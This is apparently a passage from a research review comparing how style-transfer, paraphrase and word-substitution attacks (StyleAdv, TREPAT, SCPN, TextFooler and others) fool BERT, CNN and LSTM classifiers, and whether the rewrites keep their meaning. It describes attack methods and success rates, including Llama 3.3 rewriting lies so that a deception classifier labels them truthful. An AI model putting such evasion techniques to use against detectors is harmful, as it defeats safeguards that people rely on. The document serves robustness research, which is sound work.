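Moraffah and Liu also measured how much an attack improves with more detailed feedback from BERT. They ran MAYA, another sentence-level attack, in two versions, one using only BERT's labels, as StyleAdv does, and the other using its probabilities. Using probabilities raised the success rate from 71.3 to 75.2 percent on AG's News and from 49.8 to 54.7 percent on IMDB, a set of longer film reviews. StyleAdv might likewise do a little better if it used probabilities to measure how close each rewrite came to changing BERT's answer.

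Moraffah and Liu did not include StyleAdv in their comparison of attacks, and the robustness benchmark by Chen and colleagues leaves out style transfer, so neither provides a second measurement.

### Why was hate speech harder to attack?

Qi and colleagues suggest that abusive words protect the hate-speech classifiers. These words are strong evidence for the label "hateful", and paraphrasing seldom replaces them. If an insult remains, the classifier can still recognise it even when the style of the rest of the sentence changes. This would explain why SCPN, which mostly keeps the vocabulary, succeeded on less than 8 percent of the sentences.

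The researchers offer this as a guess and did not test it. A test could compare how often the classifier is fooled by rewrites that keep an abusive word and by rewrites that lose it. The results in the table only partly fit the guess. DistilBERT was fooled much less often on hate speech (31 percent) than on news topics (90 percent), but the gap for BERT was small (51 and 58 percent). The abusive words were the same for all three classifiers, so a full explanation must also account for how much each classifier relied on them.

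The guess also explains only why a hateful sentence stays recognisable. StyleAdv attacks clean sentences too, where it succeeds if the classifier labels a harmless text hateful. Perhaps this is also hard, because restyling rarely adds an insult. Qi and colleagues report one success rate for both classes, which could hide a large difference between them.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such a difference can be in lie detection. The researchers trained ModernBERT, a newer BERT-type model, to distinguish truthful from deceptive statements. They then asked people and the language model Llama 3.3 to rewrite statements so that the classifier would change its answer. Each attacker had up to ten tries per statement and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each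 one. The instructions were to make a lie look true or a truth look false while keeping the meaning, and they didn't prescribe a style.

Llama succeeded with 90.6 percent of the lies but only 4.2 percent of the truths. The combined success rate is about 54 percent, close to StyleAdv's 51 percent on hate speech, but it describes neither class. People succeeded with about 52 percent of each. According to Pfründer and colleagues, Llama made much the same generic changes whatever the task, and the classifier associated those changes with truth. Rewrites by a language model can therefore push a classifier towards one label, making the attack seem very strong on one class and nearly useless on the other.

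### One rewrite per style: the clickbait experiment

*Emotion-Aware Clickbait Attack in Social Media* (Hasan, Soumik and Shahid, 2026) tested BERT with fixed rewriting. The language model Phi-3 rewrote 15,999 clickbait texts, mainly headlines and social media posts, in six styles. It always chose the most probable next word, so it produced one version of each text per style. The table shows the percentage of texts that each classifier still recognised as clickbait.

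| Version of the text | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.91 | 99.98 |
| Casual | 98.64 | 80.27 |
| Clickbait | 97.70 | 73.70 |
| Humorous | 97.47 | 76.00 |
| Inspirational | 96.29 | 56.78 |
| Neutral | 89.27 | 63.62 |
| Formal | 85.27 | 46.83 |

BERT lost between 1 and 15 points, depending on the style, while RoBERTa lost between 20 and 53. The RoBERTa figures may belong to another model, because Hasan and colleagues call it RoBERTa in their results but DeBERTa-v3, a different BERT-type model, in their description of the training.

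The test contains only clickbait, so accuracy is the same as recall, and a program that labelled every text clickbait would score 100 percent. The results do not show whether restyling makes ordinary headlines look like clickbait, because false alarms cannot occur. Precision is therefore always 100 percent, and F1 depends only on recall but is usually higher. For example, RoBERTa's F1 on the formal versions is 0.64, although it missed more than half of them.

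The original scores are also too high to be a fair baseline. Hasan and colleagues trained both classifiers on the full clickbait dataset, including the texts they later rewrote, so the classifiers had seen the originals with their correct labels but had not seen the rewrites. Part of the drop in scores probably comes from the rewrites being unfamiliar, and would also have occurred with new clickbait in the usual style.

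The clickbait-style rewrites give a rough idea of how much loss comes from rewording alone, since they change the wording but should still sound like clickbait. BERT lost 2 points on them and 12 more on the formal versions. RoBERTa lost 26 points on the clickbait versions and 27 more on the formal ones. So most of BERT's loss on formal text appears only when the style changes, whereas about half of RoBERTa's appears when the style hardly changes.

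A more basic problem is that clickbait is partly a matter of style. A headline is clickbait because it exaggerates or withholds the main point to make people curious. If Phi-3 turns such a headline into a sober statement, the result may no longer be clickbait, and a classifier that labels it as not clickbait would be right. BERT's largest losses come from the formal and neutral versions, where this is most likely. The study reports no check by human readers, so some of the 15 points may not be errors.

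Hasan and colleagues also argue that emotional wording makes clickbait harder to detect. They gave each text a "curiosity gap" score, which rises with excitement and positive feeling and falls when the text conveys a sense of control. They subtracted each rewrite's score from the score of a Reddit post on a similar subject. BERT recognised 94.7 percent of the texts with the highest differences and 97.4 percent of those with the lowest.

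But with this order of subtraction, the highest differences come from rewrites that arouse less curiosity than the post. Neutral rewrites, which BERT often missed, made up 29 percent of that group and almost none of the other. Applying BERT's accuracy for each style to the mix of styles in the two groups gives expected accuracies of about 95 and 97 percent. The difference in style is enough to explain the result without a separate effect of emotion.

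### Informal wording and slang

Other fixed tests have found smaller losses from informal English. Besides testing persuasion techniques, Leite and colleagues had a language model rewrite each claim once in a conversational tone, as one of six simpler attacks that also included typing errors, synonyms and back-translation. On FEVER, none of the six lowered the classifiers' scores by more than 9 points when they were given only the claim, or 10 when they were also given the evidence. On FEVEROUS, which has longer claims, the losses were mostly below 4 points.

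In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, Aluguvelly (2026) tested several features of informal writing separately. The task was natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Aluguvelly used two datasets and two models, RoBERTa-large and ELECTRA-small, a much smaller BERT-type model. A program altered the test sentences by fixed rules, and both models received the same versions.

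Slang made almost no difference. Replacing "going to" with "gonna" and "friend" with "homie" lowered either model's score by at most 1.1 points on either dataset. This is a narrow kind of restyling, since it leaves the sentence structure alone. It also changes both sentences of a pair in the same way, so words they shared before the change usually still match afterwards.

Two other changes did more harm. One was replacing words with emoji, which lowered each model's score by about 8 points on SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. ELECTRA has no emoji in its vocabulary and treats them all as the same unknown symbol. The information is lost before the model can process it, so the replacement is closer to deleting words than to changing their style.

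Adding a filler such as "no cap", "tbh" or "deadass" to the end of the second sentence lowered ELECTRA's accuracy by 9.0 points and RoBERTa's by 3.4. Both models have these words in their vocabulary, but the fillers never occurred in the training data for the task. ELECTRA often treated them as if they changed the meaning. For example, it labeled "boys play football deadass" a contradiction of a sentence about two young boys of opposing teams playing football. When examples combined slang, emoji and a filler, ELECTRA's accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.07 to 75.88 percent, and RoBERTa's from 93.12 to 82.14 percent.

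## Do CNN and LSTM classifiers lose more than BERT?

No published study appears to have tested a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on the same style rewrites, and the closest comparisons give conflicting results. A CNN detector lost fewer points than BERT when a language model rewrote fake news to sound like real news and real news to sound like a tabloid. But when a language model changed how formal a text was, it fooled an LSTM more often than it fooled BERT. In tests that replace single words, BERT has usually done better than either.

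The answer also depends on whether one compares how many points each classifier loses or the score it ends with. A classifier that starts with a higher score can lose more points and still end with the higher score, while one that starts at chance level has no points above chance to lose.

### Fake-news detectors under reversed styles

The publisher-style experiment by Wu, Guo and Hooi tested one convolutional detector, one recurrent detector and several BERT-type detectors, all trained on articles in their original wording. The main results are for the test set in which real news is rewritten in the style of the National Enquirer and fake news in the style of CNN, the news channel.

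The articles come from three datasets, each half real and half fake. PolitiFact (450 articles) and Labeled Unreliable News (LUN, 7,500 articles) cover politics, while GossipCop (7,916 articles) covers celebrities. The fake half of LUN contains equal numbers of satirical articles, hoaxes and propaganda pieces.

Wu, Guo and Hooi used text-only versions of the convolutional detector, SAFE, and the recurrent one, dEFEND. They describe dEFEND only as recurrent, which could mean an LSTM or another design, so its results may not hold for LSTMs. The table shows macro F1 in percent, averaged over ten runs.

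| Dataset | Detector | Original F1 | Drop in points | F1 after restyling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | SAFE (convolutional) | 79.85 | 8.74 | 71.11 |
| | dEFEND (recurrent) | 82.59 | 12.15 | 70.44 |
| | BERT | 84.99 | 12.68 | 72.31 |
| | RoBERTa | 87.40 | 11.23 | 76.17 |
| GossipCop | SAFE (convolutional) | 70.64 | 2.93 | 67.71 |
| | dEFEND (recurrent) | 70.74 | 4.34 | 66.40 |
| | BERT | 74.50 | 5.52 | 68.98 |
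| | RoBERTa | 74.05 | 3.05 | 71.00 |
| LUN | SAFE (convolutional) | 79.46 | 13.12 | 66.34 |
| | dEFEND (recurrent) | 80.92 | 19.16 | 61.76 |
| | BERT | 80.96 | 24.61 | 56.35 |
| | RoBERTa | 82.12 | 29.65 | 52.47 |

SAFE lost the fewest points on all three datasets. On PolitiFact and GossipCop, however, BERT started so far ahead that it still finished slightly above SAFE. On LUN, BERT finished well below SAFE. Guessing would give an F1 of about 50 percent. SAFE went from 29 points above that level to 16, and BERT went from 31 to 6. RoBERTa, which scored highest of the four on the original LUN articles, finished less than 3 points above guessing.

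The PolitiFact result is weak evidence for any ranking. PolitiFact's test set has about 90 articles, so BERT's final 1.2-point lead over SAFE is roughly one article. Averaging over ten runs reduces the effect of chance in training, but not in which articles the test set contains. LUN has about 1,500 test articles, so a ten-point gap there is about 150 articles. Wu, Guo and Hooi report two scores for BERT on the restyled LUN articles, 56.35 in one table and 53.97 in another, but both are far below SAFE's.

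The losses depend heavily on the choice of tabloid. When GPT-3.5 imitated The Sun instead of the National Enquirer, BERT lost 12.5 points on LUN rather than 24.6, and SAFE lost 7.1 rather than 13.1. SAFE's lead over BERT after the attack shrank from 10 points to 4, and dEFEND finished slightly ahead of both.

Two tabloids, two sources for the style of the fake articles and three datasets give twelve comparisons. SAFE lost fewer points than BERT in all twelve, and dEFEND did so in ten. BERT still ended with a higher score than both in all eight comparisons on PolitiFact and GossipCop, but a lower score than both in all four on LUN. The twelve results are not independent, because the same detectors classified rewrites of the same articles each time.

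Convolution probably doesn't explain why SAFE lost less than BERT on LUN, because the recurrent detector also lost less than BERT, and so did SentGCN, which represents an article as a network of connected sentences and lost 16.7 points. DualEmo, which adds measures of emotion to BERT, lost 25.0 points, almost the same as BERT alone. Wu, Guo and Hooi suggest that pretrained language models may be more prone to overfit to style. That fits the LUN results, but SentGCN lost slightly more than BERT on the other two datasets. The experiment also didn't include a BERT without pretraining, which would separate the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture.

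Some of the loss may come from emotional tone. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) reused the restyled PolitiFact articles to test a detector trained to withstand changes of sentiment, and the detector also handled the changes of publisher style well. DualEmo's results also suggest that tone matters, since it lost more than plain BERT on all three datasets. But the differences were under half a point on GossipCop and LUN, so they give little indication of how much tone contributes.

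### An LSTM and BERT on more and less formal rewrites

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) provide the closest comparison between an LSTM and BERT in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*. They tested classifiers for four tasks: recognising propaganda in single sentences, checking claims against evidence, detecting rumours in Twitter threads, and detecting hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) news articles.

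Their method, TREPAT, splits a text into fragments of about a sentence or less and asks a language model for five rewrites of each. They told the model to write less formally for three of the tasks and more formally for the Twitter threads. In one successful rewrite, "we failed to recall that they know nothing at all about catholicism" became "we forgot that they don't have a clue about catholicism".

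TREPAT has two versions. The simple version uses the rewritten fragments as they are. The full version breaks each rewrite into small changes, such as replacing "failed to recall" with "forgot", and combines them gradually, keeping the five most promising combinations at each step. Both versions search for a rewrite that changes the classifier's answer, with a limit of 50 queries per text. The table shows the percentage of texts for which they succeeded.

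| Task | Average length in words | LSTM, simple version | BERT, simple version | LSTM, full version | BERT, full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 75.5 | 56.3 | 54.6 | 38.7 |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 57.5 | 44.4 |
| Rumours | 320 | 28.9 | 17.1 | 21.5 | 14.2 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 43.3 | 30.0 | 20.8 | 18.5 |

The LSTM's predictions changed more often than BERT's in all eight comparisons. With the simple version, the difference was 12 to 19 points.

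These percentages count every changed answer, including those where the rewrite corrected a classifier's mistake, so they are not quite attack success rates. They probably exaggerate the LSTM's weakness, because the LSTM made many more errors that a rewrite could correct. Its F1 on fact-checking was 0.75, compared with 0.94 for BERT, according to *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), which introduced the benchmark that TREPAT uses.

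The benchmark's LSTM is also small, with only about one million parameters. It learns its word vectors from the labelled texts alone, so an LSTM with pretrained vectors might do better. But this LSTM splits text into the same word pieces as BERT, so a difference in vocabulary cannot explain the gap.

Most of TREPAT's success seems to come from rewording, with a change of formality adding a little. Przybyła and colleagues compared style instructions with one that simply asked for a rephrasing, using a score that rewards changed answers but penalizes altered meaning and spelling. The best style instruction scored 7 to 25 percent higher than plain rephrasing, depending on the task. The comparison averages over BERT, the LSTM and two larger language models, so it cannot show whether style matters more for one of them.

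### Syntactic paraphrases

The same benchmark includes SCPN, which paraphrases a sentence into a given grammatical structure. With SCPN, the ranking depends on the task. It changed the LSTM's answer more often than BERT's for propaganda (55 against 47 percent of cases) and rumours (55 against 38 percent). The two were almost equal for hyperpartisan news, at 94 and 92 percent. For fact-checking, SCPN changed BERT's answer more often, in 90 percent of cases against 75 for the LSTM.

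But many of the paraphrases kept little of the original texts' meaning. On an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1, they scored less than 0.4 for propaganda, about 0.3 for fact-checking and only 0.08 for news articles. TextFooler's word substitutions scored around 0.65 for propaganda.

This may also explain the odd result for fact-checking. The correct answer depends on whether the evidence supports the claim, so a different answer can be reasonable if the paraphrase loses the evidence. A classifier that carefully compares the claim and the evidence would then change its answer more often than one that does not.

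SCPN's earlier results on film reviews were 41.8 percent against an LSTM and 52.8 percent against BERT. These results do not show which model loses more either, because they come from separate papers that may have allowed different numbers of tries.

### An LSTM and a CNN on identical rewrites

In *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) tested an LSTM and a CNN on the same rewrites, but did not test BERT. Their classifiers were author profilers, which infer something about the writer from a sentence. The four tasks were to distinguish men from women in restaurant reviews, teenagers from adults in blog posts, two bloggers from each other, and Donald Trump's speeches from Barack Obama's.

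Style is legitimate evidence in these tasks, so the experiment is useful only for testing whether an LSTM and a CNN react differently when the wording changes.

The rewriting system, ParChoice, first produces many paraphrases of a sentence by combining several kinds of change. It can turn "John saw Mary" into "Mary was seen by John", replace words and phrases with entries from two paraphrase dictionaries, switch between "not" and "n't", and add typing errors common in the target style. It then needs a classifier to choose the paraphrase that looks most typical of the other group of writers.

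In the version closest to a fixed test, a simple word-based classifier trained on separate data made the choice, so neither the LSTM nor the CNN affected it. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | LSTM, original | LSTM, drop in points | CNN, original | CNN, drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men or women | 83 | 36 | 82 | 36 |
| Teenagers or adults | 62 | 22 | 63 | 21 |
| Two bloggers | 91 | 21 | 93 | 22 |
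| Trump or Obama | 82 | 23 | 64 | 7 |

The losses are almost identical except on the speeches, where the CNN lost far less accuracy. This is mostly because it started at only 64 percent, not much better than guessing between two speakers. After the rewrites, the CNN was at 57 percent and the LSTM at 59.

The results change when one of the two profilers is used to choose the paraphrases. In predicting bloggers' age, the LSTM lost 37 points and the CNN 27 on paraphrases chosen with the LSTM. On paraphrases chosen with the CNN, the CNN lost 35 points and the LSTM 21. A tester who ran only one of these versions would conclude that the architecture used for the search was the weaker one. A fair comparison of architectures therefore requires either rewrites chosen independently of all the classifiers, as in the table, or a separate search of equal length against each one, as in TREPAT.

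### Word substitution

Far more comparisons exist for word substitution, and most favour BERT. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, TextFooler left BERT with higher accuracy than a word-based CNN on every dataset, and it had to change a larger share of the words to fool BERT. On IMDB film reviews, TextFooler reduced the CNN's accuracy to zero by changing 3.5 percent of the words. Garg and Ramakrishnan also found BERT more robust than a word-based CNN and LSTM, and suggested its size and pretraining as possible reasons.

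Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) report similar results in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. They tested all three architectures with an attack called GAversary, which keeps a collection of altered versions of a text, combines those closest to fooling the classifier, and replaces more words until one version succeeds or the search reaches its limit on rounds. They compared GAversary with BAE and with A2T, another word-substitution attack. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after each attack.

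| Dataset | Classifier | Original | After A2T | After BAE | After GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | CNN | 76.8 | 44.3 | 27.6 | 5.8 |
| | LSTM | 77.9 | 38.6 | 25.0 | 7.0 |
| | BERT | 84.2 | 59.8 | 36.5 | 19.5 |
| AG's News | CNN | 91.6 | 82.2 | 73.9 | 56.9 |
| | LSTM | 91.6 | 77.5 | 73.5 | 62.1 |
| | BERT | 95.1 | 82.9 | 81.6 | 73.2 |

BERT finished highest under every attack on both datasets. It also lost the fewest points in five of the six comparisons. The exception was A2T on news, where the CNN lost 9 points and BERT lost 12. The CNN finished higher than the LSTM under A2T and BAE, but lower under GAversary.

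BERT's advantage does not make it robust. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) found that TextFooler reduced an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB from 92.1 to 10.3 percent.

The misinformation benchmark confirms that BERT's lead does not come only from making fewer initial errors. One test attacks only unreliable texts, such as propaganda and false claims, that the classifier has correctly recognised. BERT-ATTACK, a word-substitution method similar to BAE, fooled the LSTM on 85 percent of these texts in fact-checking and BERT on 62 percent. For rumours, it fooled them on 95 and 69 percent. On hyperpartisan news, where the attack could make hundreds of queries about each long article, it fooled both almost every time.

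BERT keeps its advantage even when the attack does not search for its particular weaknesses, so a harder search does not fully explain that advantage. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) took altered news texts that had fooled one model and gave them unchanged to others. Texts that had fooled an LSTM also fooled CNNs 35 percent of the time, but BERT-type models only 19 percent. Texts that had fooled a BERT-type model fooled LSTMs 36 percent of the time and CNNs 35 percent.

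Yuan and colleagues found that BERT-type models spread their attention over more words, while the other models often depend on a few keywords, so replacing one word does less damage to BERT. But whether an altered text also fooled a second model depended more on how the models split up text (into characters, word pieces or whole words) than on their architecture. Character-based models resisted texts made against word-based models nearly as well as BERT did. Some of BERT's lead over word-based CNNs and LSTMs may therefore come from its use of word pieces.

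### Why the comparisons disagree

BERT did better than the LSTM in TREPAT's test but worse than SAFE and dEFEND on LUN, although a language model rewrote the texts in both tests. The tests used different classifiers and tasks, and they also differed in how the new style related to the correct label.

TREPAT makes all the texts in a task either less formal or more formal, whether or not they are reliable. If a classifier has learned to associate informal writing with unreliable sources, making every text less formal misleads it about reliable texts but can help it classify unreliable ones. Wu, Guo and Hooi instead reversed the styles of real and fake news, so a detector that relied on style received misleading evidence about every article.

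Both results would make sense if BERT handled unfamiliar wording better than smaller networks but also learned more from style wherever style predicts the label. Its pretraining could plausibly have both effects. Nobody has tested this directly. An experiment could train a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on the same articles, then test all three on the same two sets of rewrites, one with styles assigned at random and one with styles reversed. If the explanation is right, BERT should lose the least on the first set and the most on the second.

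Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence supports a ranking only for word substitution, where BERT usually comes first and neither the CNN nor the LSTM is consistently second. For style changes, the better choice depends on how often the new style suggests the wrong label. On LUN, BERT's F1 is 1.5 points higher than SAFE's on original articles but 10 points lower on restyled ones. If F1 could be averaged like accuracy, SAFE would be the better detector once more than about 13 percent of articles had their styles reversed this way. On PolitiFact and GossipCop, BERT would remain ahead even if every article's style were reversed.

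## Do the rewritten sentences still mean the same?

The rewritten sentences often don't keep their original meaning. Qi and colleagues had people check film-review rewrites that had fooled a classifier, and only 49.5 percent still expressed the original sentiment. For restyled news articles, the main evidence comes from a language model, which labeled the central claims as matching in 86 to 89 percent of cases.

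### The human check of StyleAdv

Qi and colleagues randomly sampled 200 successful rewrites from each of three attacks, all on the film-review dataset SST-2. Three annotators independently judged whether each rewrite had the same sentiment as the original, and the majority decision counted. An attack's validity is the share of its sampled rewrites judged to have kept the original sentiment. StyleAdv scored 49.5 percent. Of the two comparison methods, SCPN scored 43 percent and GAN 3 percent.

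A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance could explain StyleAdv's lead over SCPN but not its larger lead over GAN.

The annotators could answer only yes or no when asked whether a rewrite kept the original sentiment. They presumably answered "no" whether the rewrite had become neutral, incomprehensible or the opposite of the original. Otherwise it is hard to explain why only 3 percent of GAN's rewrites passed, because even random positive and negative sentences would match the original sentiment about half the time. So the 50.5 percent of StyleAdv rewrites that failed probably did not all reverse the sentiment.

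A rewrite can also keep the sentiment and lose much of the meaning. In another experiment in the same paper, STRAP rewrote film reviews in a biblical style. "It's a stunning lyrical work of considerable force and truth" became "This is a mighty work of the lord", followed by more about power and truth. The rewrite is still praise, but it is no longer recognisably about a film.

StyleAdv fooled BERT on 91.47 percent of the SST-2 sentences that BERT had classified correctly. If 49.5 percent of those successes are valid, the attack caused a genuine error on about 45 percent of the correctly classified sentences (0.9147 × 0.495). If only these errors counted, BERT's accuracy under attack would be about 50 percent instead of 8 percent.

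This correction depends on three assumptions:

- The rewrites that fooled BERT are as valid as those in the sample. Qi and colleagues do not say which of their three classifiers the sampled rewrites had fooled.
- The annotators' majority decision is right.
- Where StyleAdv ended with an invalid rewrite, it could not have found a valid one by searching further.

The third assumption is doubtful, because StyleAdv stops after the first round in which a rewrite fools the classifier. Suppose the 50 tries were independent and each rewrite that fooled the classifier had a 49.5 percent chance of being valid. A search that continued past the invalid rewrites would then find a valid one for about 70 percent of sentences. So 45 percent is an estimate of what this attack achieved, and a more careful attack might achieve more.

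The success rates for hate speech and news topics need a similar correction, but nobody checked the validity of those rewrites.

### Why a search favours changed meanings

An attack that searches for classifier errors tends to select rewrites that change the correct label, because even a good classifier changes its answer on them. Even if only a small share of all rewrites change the correct label, they can make up most of the attack's successes.

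Suppose that 20 percent of a system's rewrites change the correct label, and that the classifier follows 90 percent of those changes. On faithful rewrites, it makes an error only 5 percent of the time. For 1,000 rewrites of texts that it originally classified correctly, the result is:

| Rewrites | Number | Classifier's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label changed | 200 | 180 |
| Correct label kept | 800 | 40 |
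| Total | 1,000 | 220 |

The tester would count 220 successes, but only 40 of them, or 18 percent, are real errors. In the other 180 cases, the rewrite changed which label was correct, and the classifier predicted the new one.

In general, let c be the share of rewrites that change the correct label, f the share of those changes that the classifier follows, and e its error rate on faithful rewrites. Then

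validity = (1 − c)e / [(1 − c)e + cf].

With a better classifier, a smaller share of the successful attacks preserve the original meaning. If the error rate on faithful rewrites were 1 percent instead of 5, that share would be only 4 percent.

With the same values for e and f, the formula gives a validity of about 49 percent if only 5.4 percent of the rewrites change the correct label. StyleAdv's 49.5 percent therefore does not mean that STRAP changes the sentiment half the time.

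When an attack gets many tries per text, even rare changes of meaning matter. Suppose a classifier always gives the correct label, and a rewriting system changes a text's correct label 5 percent of the time. With 50 independent tries per text, the attack would "succeed" on 92 percent of the texts, almost the same rate as StyleAdv achieved against BERT on film reviews, but its validity would be zero. StyleAdv's validity was well above zero, so the classifiers it fooled did make real errors.

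The problem can get worse if the rewriting system is trained to fool the classifier. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) started with an ordinary paraphraser that wrote 48 versions of each sentence from financial news. They then trained it further, rewarding versions that lowered a sentiment classifier's confidence in the correct label. A version earned no reward if one model rated it likely to contradict the original, if its Sentence-BERT similarity to the original was below 0.8, or if another model classified it as unacceptable English.

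This training raised the share of sentences with at least one successful version from 11 to 88 percent. But in a small human check, only 59 percent of the trained system's successful versions kept the correct label, while all of the ordinary paraphraser's did.

Choosing among 48 versions did no visible harm as long as the paraphraser rarely changed the label. Rewarding the paraphraser for classifier errors caused the harm, and the filters did not prevent it. StyleAdv does not train STRAP against the classifier, but it has no such filters.

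Roth and colleagues list some of the tricks their system used during training. Given the review "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye", the system sometimes cut everything after "well-intentioned", leaving only the praise, and sometimes removed only "fails to".

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several earlier attacks on review classifiers and found that, for all of them, success tended to come with a loss of the original sentiment. It concludes that the attacks in a way "cheat" by flipping the sentiment, so the resulting texts may reveal no weakness in the classifier.

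### Can a similarity score detect a changed meaning?

Checking thousands of rewrites by hand is expensive, so most researchers use automatic similarity scores. A model such as Sentence-BERT turns the original and rewritten sentences into vectors, and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 if the sentences are unrelated.

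Changing a single word can reverse a sentence's sentiment but barely move its vector. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler turned "always watchable yet hardly memorable" into "always watchable yet just memorable". BERT's label changed from negative to positive, which counted as a successful attack.

Morris and colleagues asked ten people per text whether TextFooler's changes had preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, closest to "not sure". They then found that people, on average, agreed that the meaning was the same at a similarity of 0.98.

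With this limit, a stricter limit on the similarity of each replaced word, and a grammar check, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6 to 10.6 percent on short film reviews and from 93.2 to 5.3 percent on Yelp reviews.

The limit on single words lowered the attack's success rate most. On film reviews, the rate was 52.9 percent without that limit and 28.7 percent without the limit on whole sentences. But the words in a restyled sentence often don't match the original words one to one, so a tester can't apply the single-word limit. The 0.98 limit on whole sentences is also unlikely to suit style transfer. Morris and colleagues set it for sentences that differ in only a few words, and it would probably reject most faithful restylings along with the bad ones.

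Other human checks of TextFooler were more favourable. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, which introduced the attack, people gave 92 percent of the altered film reviews the same label as the originals. The checks disagree partly because they asked people different questions. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when their meanings differ. The checks also disagree because a change in meaning does not always change the label.

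The largest of these studies supports the second explanation. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 texts, including successful rewrites from nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers. People gave the correct label to 88.8 percent of the original texts but 71.9 percent of the altered ones. They correctly labeled 85.9 percent of the texts altered by TextFooler, which is not significantly below the originals, and 55.4 percent of those altered by BAE, which is hardly better than guessing.

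People who compared TextFooler's texts with the originals rated the preservation of meaning at only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, also showed people pairs of texts from this attack. These readers rated only 17 percent of the altered film reviews and 10 percent of the altered customer reviews "very close" to the original. In one customer review, TextFooler replaced "china" with "porcelain" in a sentence about importing goods from the US and China.

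In a sentiment test, a rewritten sentence is acceptable if its original label still applies. In fact-checking, the label depends on exactly what the text claims, so even a small change of meaning can make the original label wrong.

A large language model can replace the similarity score, but it makes mistakes too. *SPARTA* (2025) tested image models by rewording the instructions that tell them which object to find. Its researchers checked 310 pairs of instructions by hand to evaluate an automatic judge based on the language model Qwen3. The judge's main weakness was accepting too many rewrites that were not true paraphrases. Most of its errors were among the pairs with the highest score, so a stricter cut-off would not have removed them.

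### Fluency and grammar

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)),

where T is the number of words or word pieces and p is the probability the model gives each one after seeing those before it. A perplexity of 200 means that the text is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 200 equally likely words. Researchers use low perplexity as a sign of fluent writing.

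On film reviews with BERT as the target, the perplexity of successful rewrites was 229 for StyleAdv, 553 for SCPN and 4,644 for GAN. StyleAdv's rewrites were much more fluent than SCPN's by this measure, but their validity was only 6.5 points higher. A fluent rewrite can still change the meaning, as when "a wonderful film" becomes "a terrible film". A successful change of style may also raise perplexity, since biblical English is less predictable to a model trained mostly on modern text.

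Counts of grammatical errors have the same limitation. With BERT as the target, SCPN and GAN had almost the same number of errors per rewrite, 3.20 and 3.34. Yet 43 percent of SCPN's rewrites kept the sentiment in the human check, compared with 3 percent of GAN's. The counts can also include features of the intended style. For example, STRAP's tweet "Are yall okay?" breaks the rules of standard English, which is part of what makes it sound like a tweet.

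Grammar checkers' results do not match people's judgments well, even on grammar. LanguageTool, which Qi and colleagues used, found errors in 17.7 percent of the altered texts in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. People who saw the originals alongside the altered texts said that the alterations had introduced errors in 40.6 percent.

A fluent rewrite with the right sentiment can still seem out of place. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) studies which altered texts make readers suspicious. It leaves out style transfer partly because a review in biblical style would not suit a reviewing website. Such a review may be a valid test of a classifier, but we learn little from it about the reviews the classifier will handle in practice.

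### Do restyled news articles keep their claims?

Wu, Guo and Hooi checked the content of restyled articles while developing SheepDog, a fake-news detector trained on articles in several tones. They had GPT-3.5 summarize the central factual claim of one version of an article, then asked it whether the other version supported that claim. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers for articles rewritten in an objective tone.

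| Dataset | Original supports the rewrite's claim | Rewrite supports the original's claim |
|---|---|---|
| GossipCop | 86.20 | 89.17 |
| LUN | 89.22 | 87.53 |

Wu, Guo and Hooi consider this reasonably high consistency. But GPT-3.5 wrote the rewrites, summarized them and judged the result. They report no comparison with human judgements, and no test of how often GPT-3.5 outputs "yes" when it compares an article with its own summary. Without such a baseline, it is unclear how many of the 11 to 14 percent of mismatches are changes of content and how many are GPT-3.5's mistakes in judging.

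An example from the paper suggests that some rewrites do change the meaning. The headline of a fake article was that police had "busted" a former president's daughter, although according to the article she had left the party before they arrived. The objective version replaced this with a headline about "recent activities" that "raise concerns". It also inserted "allegedly" into another accusation and added a conclusion. The rewrite is still an unflattering story about the same person, but it no longer contains the original's most obviously false claim.

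Wu, Guo and Hooi limited each of these rewrites to 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words, so long articles had to be shortened and may also have lost some of their meaning that way.

The check covers the rewrites used for training, not those in the publisher-style test. There, the instruction to imitate the National Enquirer may well have led GPT-3.5 to exaggerate real news or invent details. If a rewrite adds a false claim to a true report, the label "real" is no longer clearly correct, and classifying it as fake may be reasonable. An objective tone is less likely to cause this problem, so the 86 to 89 percent may be too high for the tabloid versions.

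### Controls for a sound test

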